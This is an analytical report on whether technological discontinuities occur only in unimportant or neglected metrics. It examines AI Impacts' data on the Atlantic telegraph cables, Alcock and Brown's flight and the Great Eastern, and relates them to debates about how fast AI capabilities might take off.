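# Do technological discontinuities occur only in unimportant metrics? The Atlantic telegraph, Alcock and Brown's flight, and the Great Eastern

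## What counts as a technological discontinuity, and how did AI Impacts look for them?

A technological discontinuity is a single advance that raises some measure of technology far above what its past trend predicted. Several occurred in transatlantic transport and communication. A telegraph cable laid in 1858 carried short messages between Europe and North America in hours, while the fastest ships took more than a week. That cable failed, and a second restored the service in 1866. The steamship *Great Eastern*, also of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew nonstop across the ocean at about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner.

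AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, includes all of these cases in its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a collection it began in 2015 and last revised substantially in 2020. The group's researchers wanted a baseline for how often sudden jumps occur in the history of technology. If such jumps are common, a forecast of one in AI needs less justification than if they almost never happen.

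People draw two opposed lessons from the historical record. Some conclude that AI might advance far ahead of trend with little warning, because other important technologies have done so. Others think such a jump is unlikely in AI capabilities, which attract a lot of money and talent, because past jumps occurred mostly in measures that few people were trying to improve.

The second reading depends on the difference between important and neglected metrics. A metric here is a quantity measured over time, such as the record speed for crossing the Atlantic. It is important if improving it changes things people value, such as trade, travel or military power. It is neglected if little skilled effort and money are already going into improving it, whether or not it matters to people. A metric can be both, so a jump in an important metric does not by itself refute the second reading. Grace (2020) listed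 the effect of effort on discontinuities among the questions still open in *Discontinuous progress in history*, the fullest account of the project's results.

### Why people who argue about AI takeoff care

The historical question came out of a long argument about fast takeoff, a rapid or abrupt transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, with little warning. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson, who expected something gradual like the Industrial Revolution, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did not. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration. He thought the gradual path more likely because somebody will usually work out how to build a slightly worse version of a thing before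 anybody builds the thing itself. A slightly worse version of very powerful AI would already be transforming the world.

Much planning depends on who is right. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* lists what a jump on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) would make more likely: one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a single deployment that matters more than all the others, and other very sudden events. The first two arguably require a large discontinuity. Someone who thinks large discontinuities are very unlikely therefore has less reason to prepare for a single project overtaking all others, and more reason to watch present trends and estimate when they will reach human level.

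Technological progress can be fast without being discontinuous. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no breaks. It discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, without any break in the curve. Even if the historical record contained no discontinuities, change could still come faster than governments could handle. The AI Impacts data measure how abrupt progress was relative to trend, and bear only indirectly on how many years anyone would have to react.

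### How the method turns a jump into years

Ship size and message speed have no common unit, so AI Impacts measured each advance by the number of years the old trend would have taken to produce the same improvement.

AI Impacts first had to choose metrics. Progress in cotton gins, for instance, could be measured by the cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, or the number of injuries ginning causes, and a new machine may greatly change one of these without affecting the others. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers favoured metrics that looked likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data. They excluded metrics that someone could construct to contain a jump, and metrics far from anything people care about (their example is the number of live fish in Times Square).

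They then collected the record values, meaning the best performance known at each date, and decided for each new record what the trend before it had been. By default, they treated the trend as either linear, adding the same amount every year, or exponential, growing by the same percentage every year. In doubtful cases they leaned towards exponential. They calculated the rate from only the first and last points of the stretch of history that seemed to form one trend, rather than fitting a line through all the points. If progress had sped up, they generally waited for two surprising records in a row before treating the faster pace as the new trend.

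From that rate comes an expected value for the date of the new record. If the trend is linear, the size of the discontinuity is

years ahead = (new value − expected value) ÷ yearly gain

and if it is exponential,

years ahead = log(new value ÷ expected value) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

where a metric growing at 2% a year has a growth factor of 1.02. AI Impacts gives a made-up linear example. A metric stands at 600 units and has been gaining 2 a year. Five years later a new device reaches 800. The trend predicted 610, so the excess is 190 units, or 95 years of progress. Subtracting the growth due in the interval means that a metric which stands still for a century and then catches up with its old trend in one go does not count as discontinuous.

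Alcock and Brown's transatlantic flight is a real example. It averaged 106 knots, while the fastest liners of 1909, the last record before the flight, managed about 26. AI Impacts reports this 80-knot gain as a discontinuity of 351 years. If the trend was linear, that figure implies that crossings had been getting faster by about 0.22 knots a year, or 0.23 if one ignores the ten years between the last liner record and the flight.

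How many years ahead of trend the flight was depends on the trend one picks. The steamship *Oregon* set a record of 18.6 knots in 1884, so between then and 1909 liners gained about 0.3 knots a year. At that rate, the flight was about 260 years ahead. If the same two records are treated as exponential growth of about 1.4% a year, it was roughly 95 years ahead. These are rough estimates from two data points, but they give an idea of how imprecise a figure like 351 years is. The jump itself is not in doubt, because under all of these trends the fastest crossing of 1919 would have been at 30 knots or less.

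The size of a discontinuity in years also depends on how slow progress was before it. Concorde crossed the Atlantic at 1,035 knots in 1973, nearly ten times as fast as Alcock and Brown, but counts for only 19 years because aircraft speed records had been rising steeply for half a century. Under the exponential formula, a fourfold improvement equals about 70 years of progress in a field growing at 2% a year and about 280 years in one growing at 0.5%. Some of the largest discontinuities in the collection come from metrics that had barely changed for centuries.

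AI Impacts classed a discontinuity as moderate if it equaled ten to one hundred years of previous progress and large if it equaled at least one hundred, and did not count anything under ten. The group also asked whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be surprising, and called a discontinuity robust if it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of that trend. This test excluded some very large jumps. Columbus's second voyage was much faster than his first, a jump equal to 1,465 years of progress, but there was so little history of earlier crossings that the result means little, and AI Impacts attributes it to factors such as noise and the crew's experience. The Eiffel Tower, a jump of about 10,000 years in the record for the tallest structure ever built, is also not on the list of large robust discontinuities.

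### What the search found

The project covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis. AI Impacts counted the following.

| | Ten years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

One event can cause a jump in several trends. The 1919 flight, for example, broke records for both carrying passengers across the Atlantic and carrying a military payload. The 88 discontinuities come from 63 events, and the 14 that were both large and robust come from ten. Those ten are the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the transatlantic telegraphs of 1858 and 1866, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the first nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun (a German First World War artillery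 piece that fired shells to a record altitude), the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and a ceramic that superconducts at a much higher temperature than any earlier material.

In the period the researchers examined, 32% of the trends contained at least one large robust jump. An average trend had only about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any given year, but these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend, and 38% in the trends that had at least one.

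The yearly figure is the least reliable of the three. It averages the rates for each trend, counting short and long trends equally. Pooling the years from all the metrics instead gives a rate of about 0.02%, but AI Impacts warns that thousands of years of poor early data strongly affect that result.

After the investigation, Grace thought discontinuities were more common than she had previously believed, "though still not that common". In its earlier review of AGI, AI Impacts had described jumps of more than ten years as rare and said it had verified around five. Part of the increase came from more systematic measurement, which picked up cases that look unremarkable on a graph.

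### Why the rates are at most a loose upper bound

To find its 38 trends, AI Impacts began with around ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. The researchers asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They also offered bounties, which Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported were between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples. This non-random sample should contain far more jumps than technology at large. AI Impacts acknowledges this and offers its rates as a "loose upper bound" for similar trends. The trends also overlap. Four of the ten large robust events come from three closely related measures of how fast something can cross the Atlantic.

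Two facts weakly offset the bias from paying people for examples, though neither comes close to cancelling it. The researchers looked at some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. They also found a number of discontinuities where they had not been looking for any.

A less selective sample gives a lower figure. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were presumably not thinking about discontinuities. After reading briefly about each, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity and 13 might have, and rated 12 of them (24% of the sample) as "big". Sempere guessed that a third of the 12 would count as large and robust under closer study, which gives 4 in 50, and rounded this up to about 10%. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts project replied that the group had already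 examined eight of the 50 and found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. Three in eight is close to Sempere's guess of a third, but eight cases are too few to settle much.

The 10% and the 32% do not measure quite the same thing. Sempere assessed whole technologies, some as broad as robotics, based on one person's reading of encyclopedia articles, while AI Impacts used specific numerical metrics. Still, 10% seems the better starting point for a technology that nobody has singled out as prone to sudden jumps. Both figures refer to a jump at some point in a long history. The chance of one at a particular moment, such as the arrival of human-level AI, would be considerably lower unless something about that moment made a jump more likely.

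The underlying data are also rough. The researchers gathered most of them from what they could easily find online, and they say on the page about passenger crossings that they had not verified its figures. AI Impacts expects the collection to contain many minor errors. The label "robust" reflects Grace's judgement of each case, not a statistical test. Grace would not have been surprised to see one or two of the ten events change on further checking, but would have been surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

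## How large were the three jumps, what caused them, and did they matter?

### The telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866

Before the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, messages crossed the Atlantic by ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* (2020) gives that cable as a discontinuity of 2,085 years and the second cable, in 1866, as another of 1,335 years. Both figures are for a message of 140 characters, or about 25 words, which is a somewhat arbitrary length.

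The length of the message matters because the 1858 cable was very slow. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to President James Buchanan took about 16 hours. At that rate, roughly 147 words a day, a message of 1,400 words would have taken nine and a half days. Ships often crossed in about that time, however long the letters they carried, so they were quicker for messages above about 1,400 words. For a ship that crossed in seven days, the break-even point was just over 1,000 words.

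The 16 hours may overstate how slow the cable was. George Saward, the cable company's secretary, wrote to *The Times* that Newfoundland had received the Queen's message in 67 minutes and then repeated it back to Ireland as a check. The *Colonist*, a New Zealand newspaper, reprinted his letter that November under the title *The Atlantic Telegraph*. The 16 hours seems to be the time for the return copy. At Saward's rate, the break-even point would be about 20,000 words. Saward had an interest in making the cable look good, but Buchanan's 143-word reply also went faster than the 16-hour figure suggests, taking ten hours according to Cookson's *The Transatlantic Telegraph Cable*. A faster first cable would make the 1858 jump larger and the 1866 improvement smaller.

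People had put a lot of money and work into the cable by then. The American businessman Cyrus Field led the project and raised most of the money in Britain. In return for priority for its messages, the British Treasury promised £14,000 a year, which American Heritage gives as 4% of the expected capital cost of £350,000. Both countries' navies lent ships. In August 1857 the cable snapped before the ships were out of sight of land, and after a repair it parted again in deep water, 335 miles out, because a workman did not ease the brake in time. In June 1858 it failed three times. According to the historical study *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*, the banker William Brown then wanted to sell the remaining cable and wind up the company. Field and several allies talked the board into one last attempt, and on 5 August the ships landed both ends.

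The cable failed within weeks, partly because the company had rushed it. Its copper core was thin, and the insulation had melted along many miles when the cable lay in the sun during an unusually hot June. The company's electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, also sent pulses of thousands of volts through it, which most likely made existing faults worse. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had worked out much of what a better cable would need. He built a receiver that could detect very weak currents, and found that some commercial copper conducted nearly twice as well as other copper sold for the same purpose.

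Field could not raise enough money for another attempt until 1864. The new cable had nearly three times as much copper per mile, and the copper was purer. It broke in 1865 after more than a thousand miles had been laid, but a replacement reached Newfoundland in July 1866 and carried about eight words a minute. The jump therefore followed nearly ten years of public failures and much gradual engineering. Telegraphs had also been working on land since the 1840s. AI Impacts had expected this metric to be more likely to jump because it excludes technologies that work only on land or over short distances.

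### What the 1866 cable was worth

The best evidence that the telegraph mattered comes from the cotton trade. Cotton made up more than half of American exports at the time, and merchants in New York had to buy it without knowing what it would sell for in Liverpool. Steinwender (*Real Effects of Information Frictions*, 2018) used reports in the *New York Times* and the *Liverpool Mercury* to reconstruct prices, shipments and the age of the latest news on 604 working days from July 1865 to July 1867. The cable began working halfway through this period.

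Before the cable, news from Liverpool was on average ten working days old when it reached New York, compared with 1.3 days afterwards. For example, Liverpool's cotton price rose 12% in the two days to 30 September 1865, but the news did not reach New York until 9 October, when the price there jumped and exporters shipped unusually large amounts.

| | Year before the cable | Year after |
|---|---|---|
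| Average gap between Liverpool and New York prices (pence per pound) | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Average daily exports, New York to Liverpool (bales) | 460 | 632 |

The price gap fell by 35% and its variance by 93%. Exports rose by 37% and became more variable, because merchants could now respond to changes in demand. Steinwender estimates the total gain at 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three quarters of it came from sending cotton at better times and the rest from sending more.

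A comparison of one year with the next could reflect changes other than the cable, especially as the American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin. Steinwender therefore also looked at variation within each year. Weather made some steamships faster than others, and the cable sometimes broke down for a few days. The two cities' prices diverged more when the news was older, whatever the reason for the delay. Before the cable, New York's prices also followed the Liverpool prices that ships had brought, and did not respond to Liverpool's prices from the previous day, which had not yet reached New York. Few people expected the fifth attempt at a cable to succeed, so traders are unlikely to have timed their trades to its opening.

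The evidence on prices is stronger than the evidence on trade volume. For about four weeks in May 1866, the threat of war between Austria and Prussia made exporting unprofitable. Without those weeks, the rise in exports is only about 130 bales a day, with a standard error of 80. The rise becomes much larger and clearer once Steinwender accounts for transport costs.

Few people could afford to use the cable. PBS's *How the Early Cable Was Used* gives the first price as ten dollars a word with a ten-word minimum, so the shortest message cost about ten weeks' pay for a skilled workman. Businesses sent around 90% of the early traffic, and in three months of 1867 the cable carried 2,772 commercial messages, 5% of its capacity. The cable could still affect a whole market because the cotton exchanges displayed telegraphed prices in their newsrooms, where any merchant could read them for free.

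All of these benefits came from the second cable. The first had some uses, such as letting the British government cancel an order for two regiments to leave Canada, which saved about £50,000. But Steinwender describes it as too slow for commerce, and it never opened to the public. AI Impacts' larger figure, 2,085 years, is for this first cable, which was worth much less than the second.

### A broader measure that hardly jumped

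Engineers often rate a communication system by its bandwidth-distance product, which is the amount of data it carries per second multiplied by the distance it carries the data. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no discontinuity of ten years or more in this product between 1840 and 2015. The page carries a notice from January 2023 that it contains uncorrected errors, though AI Impacts thinks these probably do not affect the conclusion.

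The two results are compatible. The first Atlantic cable delivered a short note days earlier than a ship could, but it carried very little data. Its bandwidth-distance product is compared with that of other telecommunications, including lines that do not cross an ocean, so its speed advantage over ships does not count on that metric.

The smoothness also depends on the choice of trend. AI Impacts preferred a curve with a rising growth rate because it fitted the data well. Optical fibre was 27 years ahead of an ordinary exponential trend. AI Impacts thinks this figure is probably too high, because the data leave out later improvements to the coaxial cables that fibre replaced. Even 27 years is a far smaller jump than the ones in transatlantic message speed.

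### Alcock and Brown's flight

The 1919 jump came from aircraft gaining enough range to cross the Atlantic, not from a sudden large increase in their speed. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner of 1909. An Atlantic crossing at that speed would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But the aeroplane could fly only a few hundred feet at a time, and the shortest useful crossing was around 1,600 miles.

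Over the next sixteen years, aircraft improved in both speed and range, but the gains in speed didn't affect the transatlantic record because no aeroplane could make the trip without stopping. When Alcock and Brown flew a modified Vickers Vimy bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland, the record reflected all those gains at once. AI Impacts' figure of 351 years mostly measures how much faster than ships aircraft had become by the time they had the range to cross.

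This is a threshold crossing, in which a steadily improving technology is already well ahead on a metric when it first becomes good enough to compete. For this to happen, the new technology must be improving faster than the old one, and something other than the metric must keep it from competing until it has overtaken. If aircraft had gained range earlier or speed later, there might have been no jump. Someone who tracked the speed and range of aircraft separately could have seen that the Atlantic record was likely to jump, even though the record itself showed no sign of it. Similarly, the telegraph already sent messages over land much faster than a ship could carry them, but it needed a cable long and sound enough to cross the ocean.

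The *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize for the first nonstop flight and suspended it during the First World War. Several crews prepared to compete in 1919, so plenty of skilled people were working on crossing the Atlantic by air, but the prize paid nothing extra for a faster flight. The war had also driven the development of aircraft like the Vimy for reasons unrelated to transatlantic travel.

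Alcock and Brown's flight gave travellers almost nothing at first, because regular passenger service by aeroplane across the North Atlantic did not begin until 1939, twenty years later. The flight still set a record in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel*, which counts any system that could have delivered a live person across the ocean "with high probability", whether or not anyone could buy a ticket. One successful flight is weak evidence that the probability was high. The metric is important because faster crossings eventually changed how people travelled and did business.

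Liners had made much steadier progress. From 1841 to 1909, the speed records in AI Impacts' data come from holders of the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular Atlantic service. Shipping companies wanted the title, and in those 68 years no ship was more than ten years ahead of trend. Only the *Oregon*, in 1884, was ten years ahead. After 1919 there were four more jumps of 19 to 25 years, the last in 1974. AI Impacts suggests that by then people were paying less attention to the Atlantic record. For instance, a plane built in 1965 set a record for subsonic airliners in 1979, and could presumably have set it years earlier. AI Impacts says the contrast with the Blue Riband years "weakly supports" a link between discontinuities and metrics that get less attention.

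"Weakly" seems right. Ships of broadly the same kind competed for the Blue Riband, and their competition could not have kept aeroplanes from overtaking them all. The smooth period also has the densest records, so a gap in the data is less likely to look like a jump.

### The *Great Eastern*

The *Great Eastern* was enormous by the standards of 1858, but estimates of how far ahead of its time it was range from 11 years to more than 400. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) had no long record for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest battleships instead. This seems reasonable for the 1850s, because the liner *Persia*, the largest ship in the world when it was launched three years before the *Great Eastern*, was only slightly bigger than the biggest warships.

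The table gives the main results. Builder's old measurement is a historical British estimate of a ship's cargo capacity, calculated from its length and breadth. Displacement is the ship's weight.

| What is measured | Compared with | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's old measurement | Navy ships, exponential trend | 416 |
| Displacement | Navy ships, exponential trend | 407 |
| Either of these | Navy ships, hyperbolic trend | 11 or 13 |
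| Length | Passenger ships, until a longer one appeared | 41 |

The first two figures are large because the exponential trend was slow. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons by the builder's formula, about six times as much as the Navy's largest ship of 1852. If that increase equals 416 years of progress, warships must have been growing by only about 0.4% a year. The builder's formula suits steamships badly, but measuring by displacement gives nearly the same answer, so the formula did not cause the jump.

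Warships had been growing faster and faster, and AI Impacts found that a hyperbola fitted their tonnage well. On this curve, one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted ship becomes infinitely large. Any ship launched in 1858 could therefore be at most about 11 years ahead of the trend. We can learn very little about the *Great Eastern* from the low estimate, but it does show that the 400-year figure depends on assuming that growth would have stayed slow.

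Nuño Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, compared lengths instead. At 211 metres, the *Great Eastern* was a little less than twice as long as earlier passenger ships, and no ship exceeded that length until the *Oceanic* in 1899, 41 years later. Length understates the jump in overall size, since a ship twice as long, wide and deep has eight times the volume. But the 41 years are a more useful measure of how premature the ship was, because they are how long other builders took to catch up, whereas AI Impacts estimated how long the old rate of growth would have taken to produce such a large ship. The wait was similar by other measures, with no ship exceeding its gross tonnage until 1901 or its capacity of 4,000 passengers until 1913.

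Iron made a ship as large as the *Great Eastern* possible. The longest wooden warships the Royal Navy ever built, the *Mersey* and the *Orlando*, were about half as long and still suffered from the strain on their hulls. The *Great Eastern* had a double hull of wrought iron, with internal walls that stiffened it and divided it into compartments. The Navy's first iron-hulled armoured ship, HMS *Warrior* of 1860, was another jump, 77 years ahead of the trend for earlier warships in tonnage by builder's old measurement. AI Impacts notes that some credit the *Warrior*'s design to John Scott Russell, who built the *Great Eastern* with the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel.

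But the *Persia* was also made of iron and was not much larger than a battleship, so the new material does not explain why anyone skipped the sizes in between. Brunel wanted a ship that could carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling, but there was too little demand for one. The ship's first voyage to America earned $120,000 instead of the $700,000 the company had expected, and the owners owed $5,000 a day in interest. After a rock tore a hole in the hull, repairs were difficult because the ship was too big for the usual methods. AI Impacts attributes the jump to some combination of technical innovation and poor financial decisions. Shipowners certainly cared about size, but they would pay only for as much as they expected to be profitable, and Brunel's company had misjudged the profit.

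The *Great Eastern* became useful for laying telegraph cable, which its builders had not planned for. In 1857 no ship could hold the whole Atlantic cable, so two warships carried half each. The *Great Eastern* could carry all of the heavier cable of the 1860s, a load of about 4,000 tons, or roughly 70% of the total weight of the Navy's largest ship of 1852. It laid the cable that succeeded in 1866, and a few weeks later helped to recover and complete the one lost the year before. Grace doubts that the 1866 cable strictly needed such a large ship, since the first Atlantic cable was laid without one.

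## Do jumps cluster in metrics that few people are trying to improve?

Paul Christiano's case for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds* relies on many people looking for improvements at once. Suppose ten improvements of about 7% each would together double some metric. If firms can profit from each one, they will probably find and sell them separately, and the record will rise in small steps. If nobody cares about the metric, all ten may go unused until somebody combines them, perhaps for an unrelated reason, and the record doubles at once. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that forgot to set up a sales department and whose sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight once it has one.

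Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the same argument in 2021, during a debate between Christiano, Yudkowsky and others. Shah expects discontinuities to be less likely in areas that get more effort, because people have already found more of the easy gains there.

This only works if, as Christiano assumes, there are intermediate versions that are almost as good. Another participant in the debate suggested describing a field by how lumpy its possible discoveries are and how much effort goes into finding them. If there is nothing useful between the old technology and the new one, extra effort may make the jump happen sooner without making it smaller.

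Neglected metrics would also show more discontinuities because they tend to improve slowly, and the same improvement equals more years of progress when the earlier rate was slow. So a link between neglect and discontinuities could appear in the data even if sudden doublings were equally common in all metrics.

### Three different claims

People often confuse three claims about where jumps occur. The strongest, that they occur only in unimportant metrics, is false, because the 1866 telegraph cable changed prices and shipments in one of the largest trades of its time.

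Someone could instead claim that jumps occur only in neglected metrics, whether or not those metrics matter. One clear jump in a metric that many people were already working hard to improve would refute this claim.

A weaker claim is that jumps are more common in neglected metrics. This claim is about rates, so individual cases cannot establish or refute it. It is closest to what Christiano believes. In the 2021 debate he said that where there is a lot of spending and impact, most progress is gradual by most measures, and he has called nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

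### What the AI Impacts categories show

The best statistical evidence for the weaker claim comes from how AI Impacts classified its 38 trends. In its classification, a "feature" measures something good but far from the activity's whole purpose, such as the size of a ship. A "performance proxy" roughly measures the purpose itself, such as the cotton one person can gin in a day, and a "value proxy" also accounts for costs. AI Impacts separately noted whether each metric concerned a usable product, a basic physical quantity, an industry or society at large.

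| | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Large ones per trend | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 81% |
| All other metrics | 22 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 32% |

This big difference is weaker evidence than it looks. The counts include non-robust jumps, and since the whole collection has only 20 robust ones, more than 70% of the 73 in product features must be non-robust. The 73 are also far from independent. At least 53 come from nine trends in ship size, structure height and the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and Columbus's second voyage alone counts three times. The 17 jumps in the size of Royal Navy ships disappear if one expects hyperbolic growth.

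Grace describes the categories as loose divisions and looked for patterns in them after collecting the data. She also points out that product features may be easier to measure, which would make jumps in them easier to find. There were only three value proxies, all hard to measure, and none showed a discontinuity.

All three of this report's main cases seem to be product features. AI Impacts gives ship size as an example of one. It does not say how it classed the speed of passengers and messages across the Atlantic, but its totals make any other category implausible. Passenger speed, for instance, had seven discontinuities, while the six product performance proxies had two in total.

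A feature is not necessarily neglected, however. Shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband for decades, even though the speed of a crossing was only one of the things passengers wanted from a liner. Message speed fits the category even less well, since a transatlantic telegraph was built mostly to deliver short messages quickly. The categories reflect how much of an activity's purpose a metric captures. That is at best a rough guide to how hard people were trying to improve the metric, which is the question Grace left open.

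### Nuclear weapons and superconductors

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the view that jumps occur only in neglected metrics. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, this figure rose from around 0.5 to 2. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 rated around 4,500, a jump that AI Impacts puts at about 7,000 years of progress. The metric mattered for military power, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

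The project's cost doesn't show how neglected the metric was beforehand. Grace presumes the spending was a sharp increase over earlier explosives research. She also notes that people seem to have realized such a weapon was possible only when it was already worth attempting on a huge scale. A sudden rise in effort may cause a jump even where more effort normally produces steady gains. But nuclear weapons also depend on a chain reaction, which needs a critical mass of material, so there was no obvious series of slightly better bombs between TNT and fission. I think this explains the jump better than neglect does, because chemists could have worked much harder on conventional explosives without getting anywhere near 4,500.

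Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion, although AI Impacts calls its evidence on this weak. That fits the idea that measures that include cost improve more smoothly. The increase in explosive power per weight was still important, because one aircraft could now destroy a city.

Scientists had been studying superconductors for decades before the record temperature jumped. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. The first, mercury, was discovered in 1911 and worked only below 4.2 kelvin. The record then rose gradually, and physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers who had given up on the usual metal alloys found a ceramic that reached roughly that limit. The following year a related ceramic passed 90 kelvin, about 57 kelvin above the earlier trend. At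 the trend's rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, that gain would have taken about 140 years.

Grace does not say how many people had been looking for warmer superconductors. The subject was prominent enough for the 1957 theory to win a Nobel Prize, so it seems wrong to call the metric neglected. But ceramics may well have been a neglected place to look. The 1986 discovery set off a rush of research into similar materials, which suggests that attention made the next jump come sooner.

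| Metric | Was it important? | Was it neglected beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of short messages across the Atlantic, 1858 and 1866 | Yes, at least by 1866 | No. The cable project had money, ships and government support |
| Speed of crossing the Atlantic, 1919 | Yes, though travellers benefited much later | Not by liners. Aircraft makers had little reason to target this record |
| Ship size, 1858 | Partly. Extra size helped only if it paid | Partly. Shipowners wanted larger ships, but few wanted one that large |
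| Explosive power per weight, 1945 | Yes | Unclear before the war, certainly not during the Manhattan Project |
| Highest superconducting temperature, 1987 | Yes for physics, less clear for everyday use | Probably not overall, though ceramics may have been |

These entries are judgements, and several depend on how one defines a field. None of the five metrics was clearly both unimportant and neglected. The table can't show whether neglect makes jumps more common, because it includes only metrics that jumped.

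### Sempere's 50 technologies and Shah's reply

Nuño Sempere brought the survey of 50 technologies into the 2021 debate because its 24% rate of big discontinuities was much higher than the 5% that other participants kept mentioning. Excluding printing, whose jump came centuries before the others, the average wait for a big discontinuity was 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the technology's beginning, whichever was later. That suggests a chance of roughly 1% a year for technologies that have such a jump at all, though Sempere warned against taking this conversion too literally.

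Shah accepted 24% as a reasonable estimate for a jump at some point in a field's history, but argued that many of the 12 cases behind it did not count against the effort argument. In five of them Shah thought few people had been trying to improve the thing that jumped:

- In aviation, Shah knew of few people working on powered flight before the Wright brothers, and their aeroplane at first had little effect on anything people cared about.
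- Scribes in Europe were producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year before the printing press, using perhaps 25,000 person-years of labour, but presumably far less work went into improving the process.
- Hardly anyone had been trying to do what the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, made possible.
- Cars had only just become commercially viable when Ford sped up their production.
- The amount of petroleum people used rose quickly, but nobody had been trying to maximize that. Shah thought the ability to heat a home or travel a long way would be a better test.

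Shah doubted that three others were discontinuities of the relevant kind. Radar improved quickly because governments put much more effort into it during the Second World War, as a believer in gradual progress would predict. Radio seemed to advance through frequent innovations, though Shah admitted that AI Impacts had made its progress look smooth by using a curve one would not have chosen in advance. The type of transistor Sempere had in mind was at first slower and less reliable than its predecessor, and took decades to show its full advantages.

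That leaves nuclear weapons, spaceflight, rockets and aluminium. Shah conceded that the first two were sudden despite enormous effort, and attributed them to new physical possibilities. He thought that rockets and probably aluminium were relevant discontinuities too. This total of four matches Sempere's guess of 4 in 50 for large robust jumps, although Shah and Sempere reached that number in different ways.

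Shah acknowledged not having looked closely at most of these technologies. The manuscript figures are the only numbers in the reply that are relevant to prior effort, and even there the amount of work on better methods is a guess. The reply shows that neglect could explain a good share of Sempere's list, but readers who don't already find the argument plausible would want more evidence that these fields were neglected.

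### Which field was neglected?

Another commenter in the 2021 debate objected that the argument's predictions depend on how one defines a field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers began, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. Small startups sometimes beat large companies, and one can always say afterwards that the startups were the only ones working on their particular problem.

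Alcock and Brown's flight shows that how crowded a field looks depends heavily on how it is defined. Before 1919, many people were trying to improve Atlantic passenger travel, but the airplane came from outside that field.

Christiano replied that a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one and needs a lot of work to catch up. People in a small field may ignore it until it overtakes the old one, but in a big field they usually notice its promise and invest heavily well before then, so an observer can follow two continuous curves and see roughly when they will cross. He also thought that if new technologies that few people were working on often made sudden leaps in valuable fields, we should see this in the history of solar panels, semiconductors and other technologies. He believed such leaps accounted for only a small share of progress.

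This is a good answer to whether a jump will come as a surprise, but it does not explain why the Atlantic record jumped after aircraft had improved in public for 16 years, with heavy investment during the war. The first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957, is a similar case. A missile that coasts for most of its flight needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record for carrying a military payload across had managed 288 knots. The missile flew at around 10,000 knots, a jump of about 500 years. Grace thinks that people watching rocket speeds could have predicted it. Heavy investment might have made the missile arrive earlier, or made its arrival easier to foresee, but a missile much slower than 7,000 knots would still have failed to cross.

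Others in the debate suggested that progress should be smoother in broad fields because jumps in their many parts average out. That seems right for something like total economic output, but less so when one part matters far more than the rest, as nuclear weapons did within military technology.

### How to avoid a circular argument

The claim that jumps occur in neglected fields can never turn out false if we call a field neglected because somebody found a large improvement in it. To test the claim, researchers would need to measure effort before the jump, for example by counting the people working on a metric or the money spent on it during the previous ten years. They would also have to decide whether work on aircraft counts as work on Atlantic travel before looking at what happened in 1919. And they would need to compare metrics that had been improving at similar rates, or correct for the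 fact that a jump of a given size equals more years of progress when the earlier trend was slow.

I don't know of any study that does all this for a broad sample of technologies. A partial substitute is to choose a metric that firms clearly want to improve and see how smoothly it changes. Unit cost, the cost of making one unit of a product, is a good candidate because lower costs usually mean higher profits or more sales.

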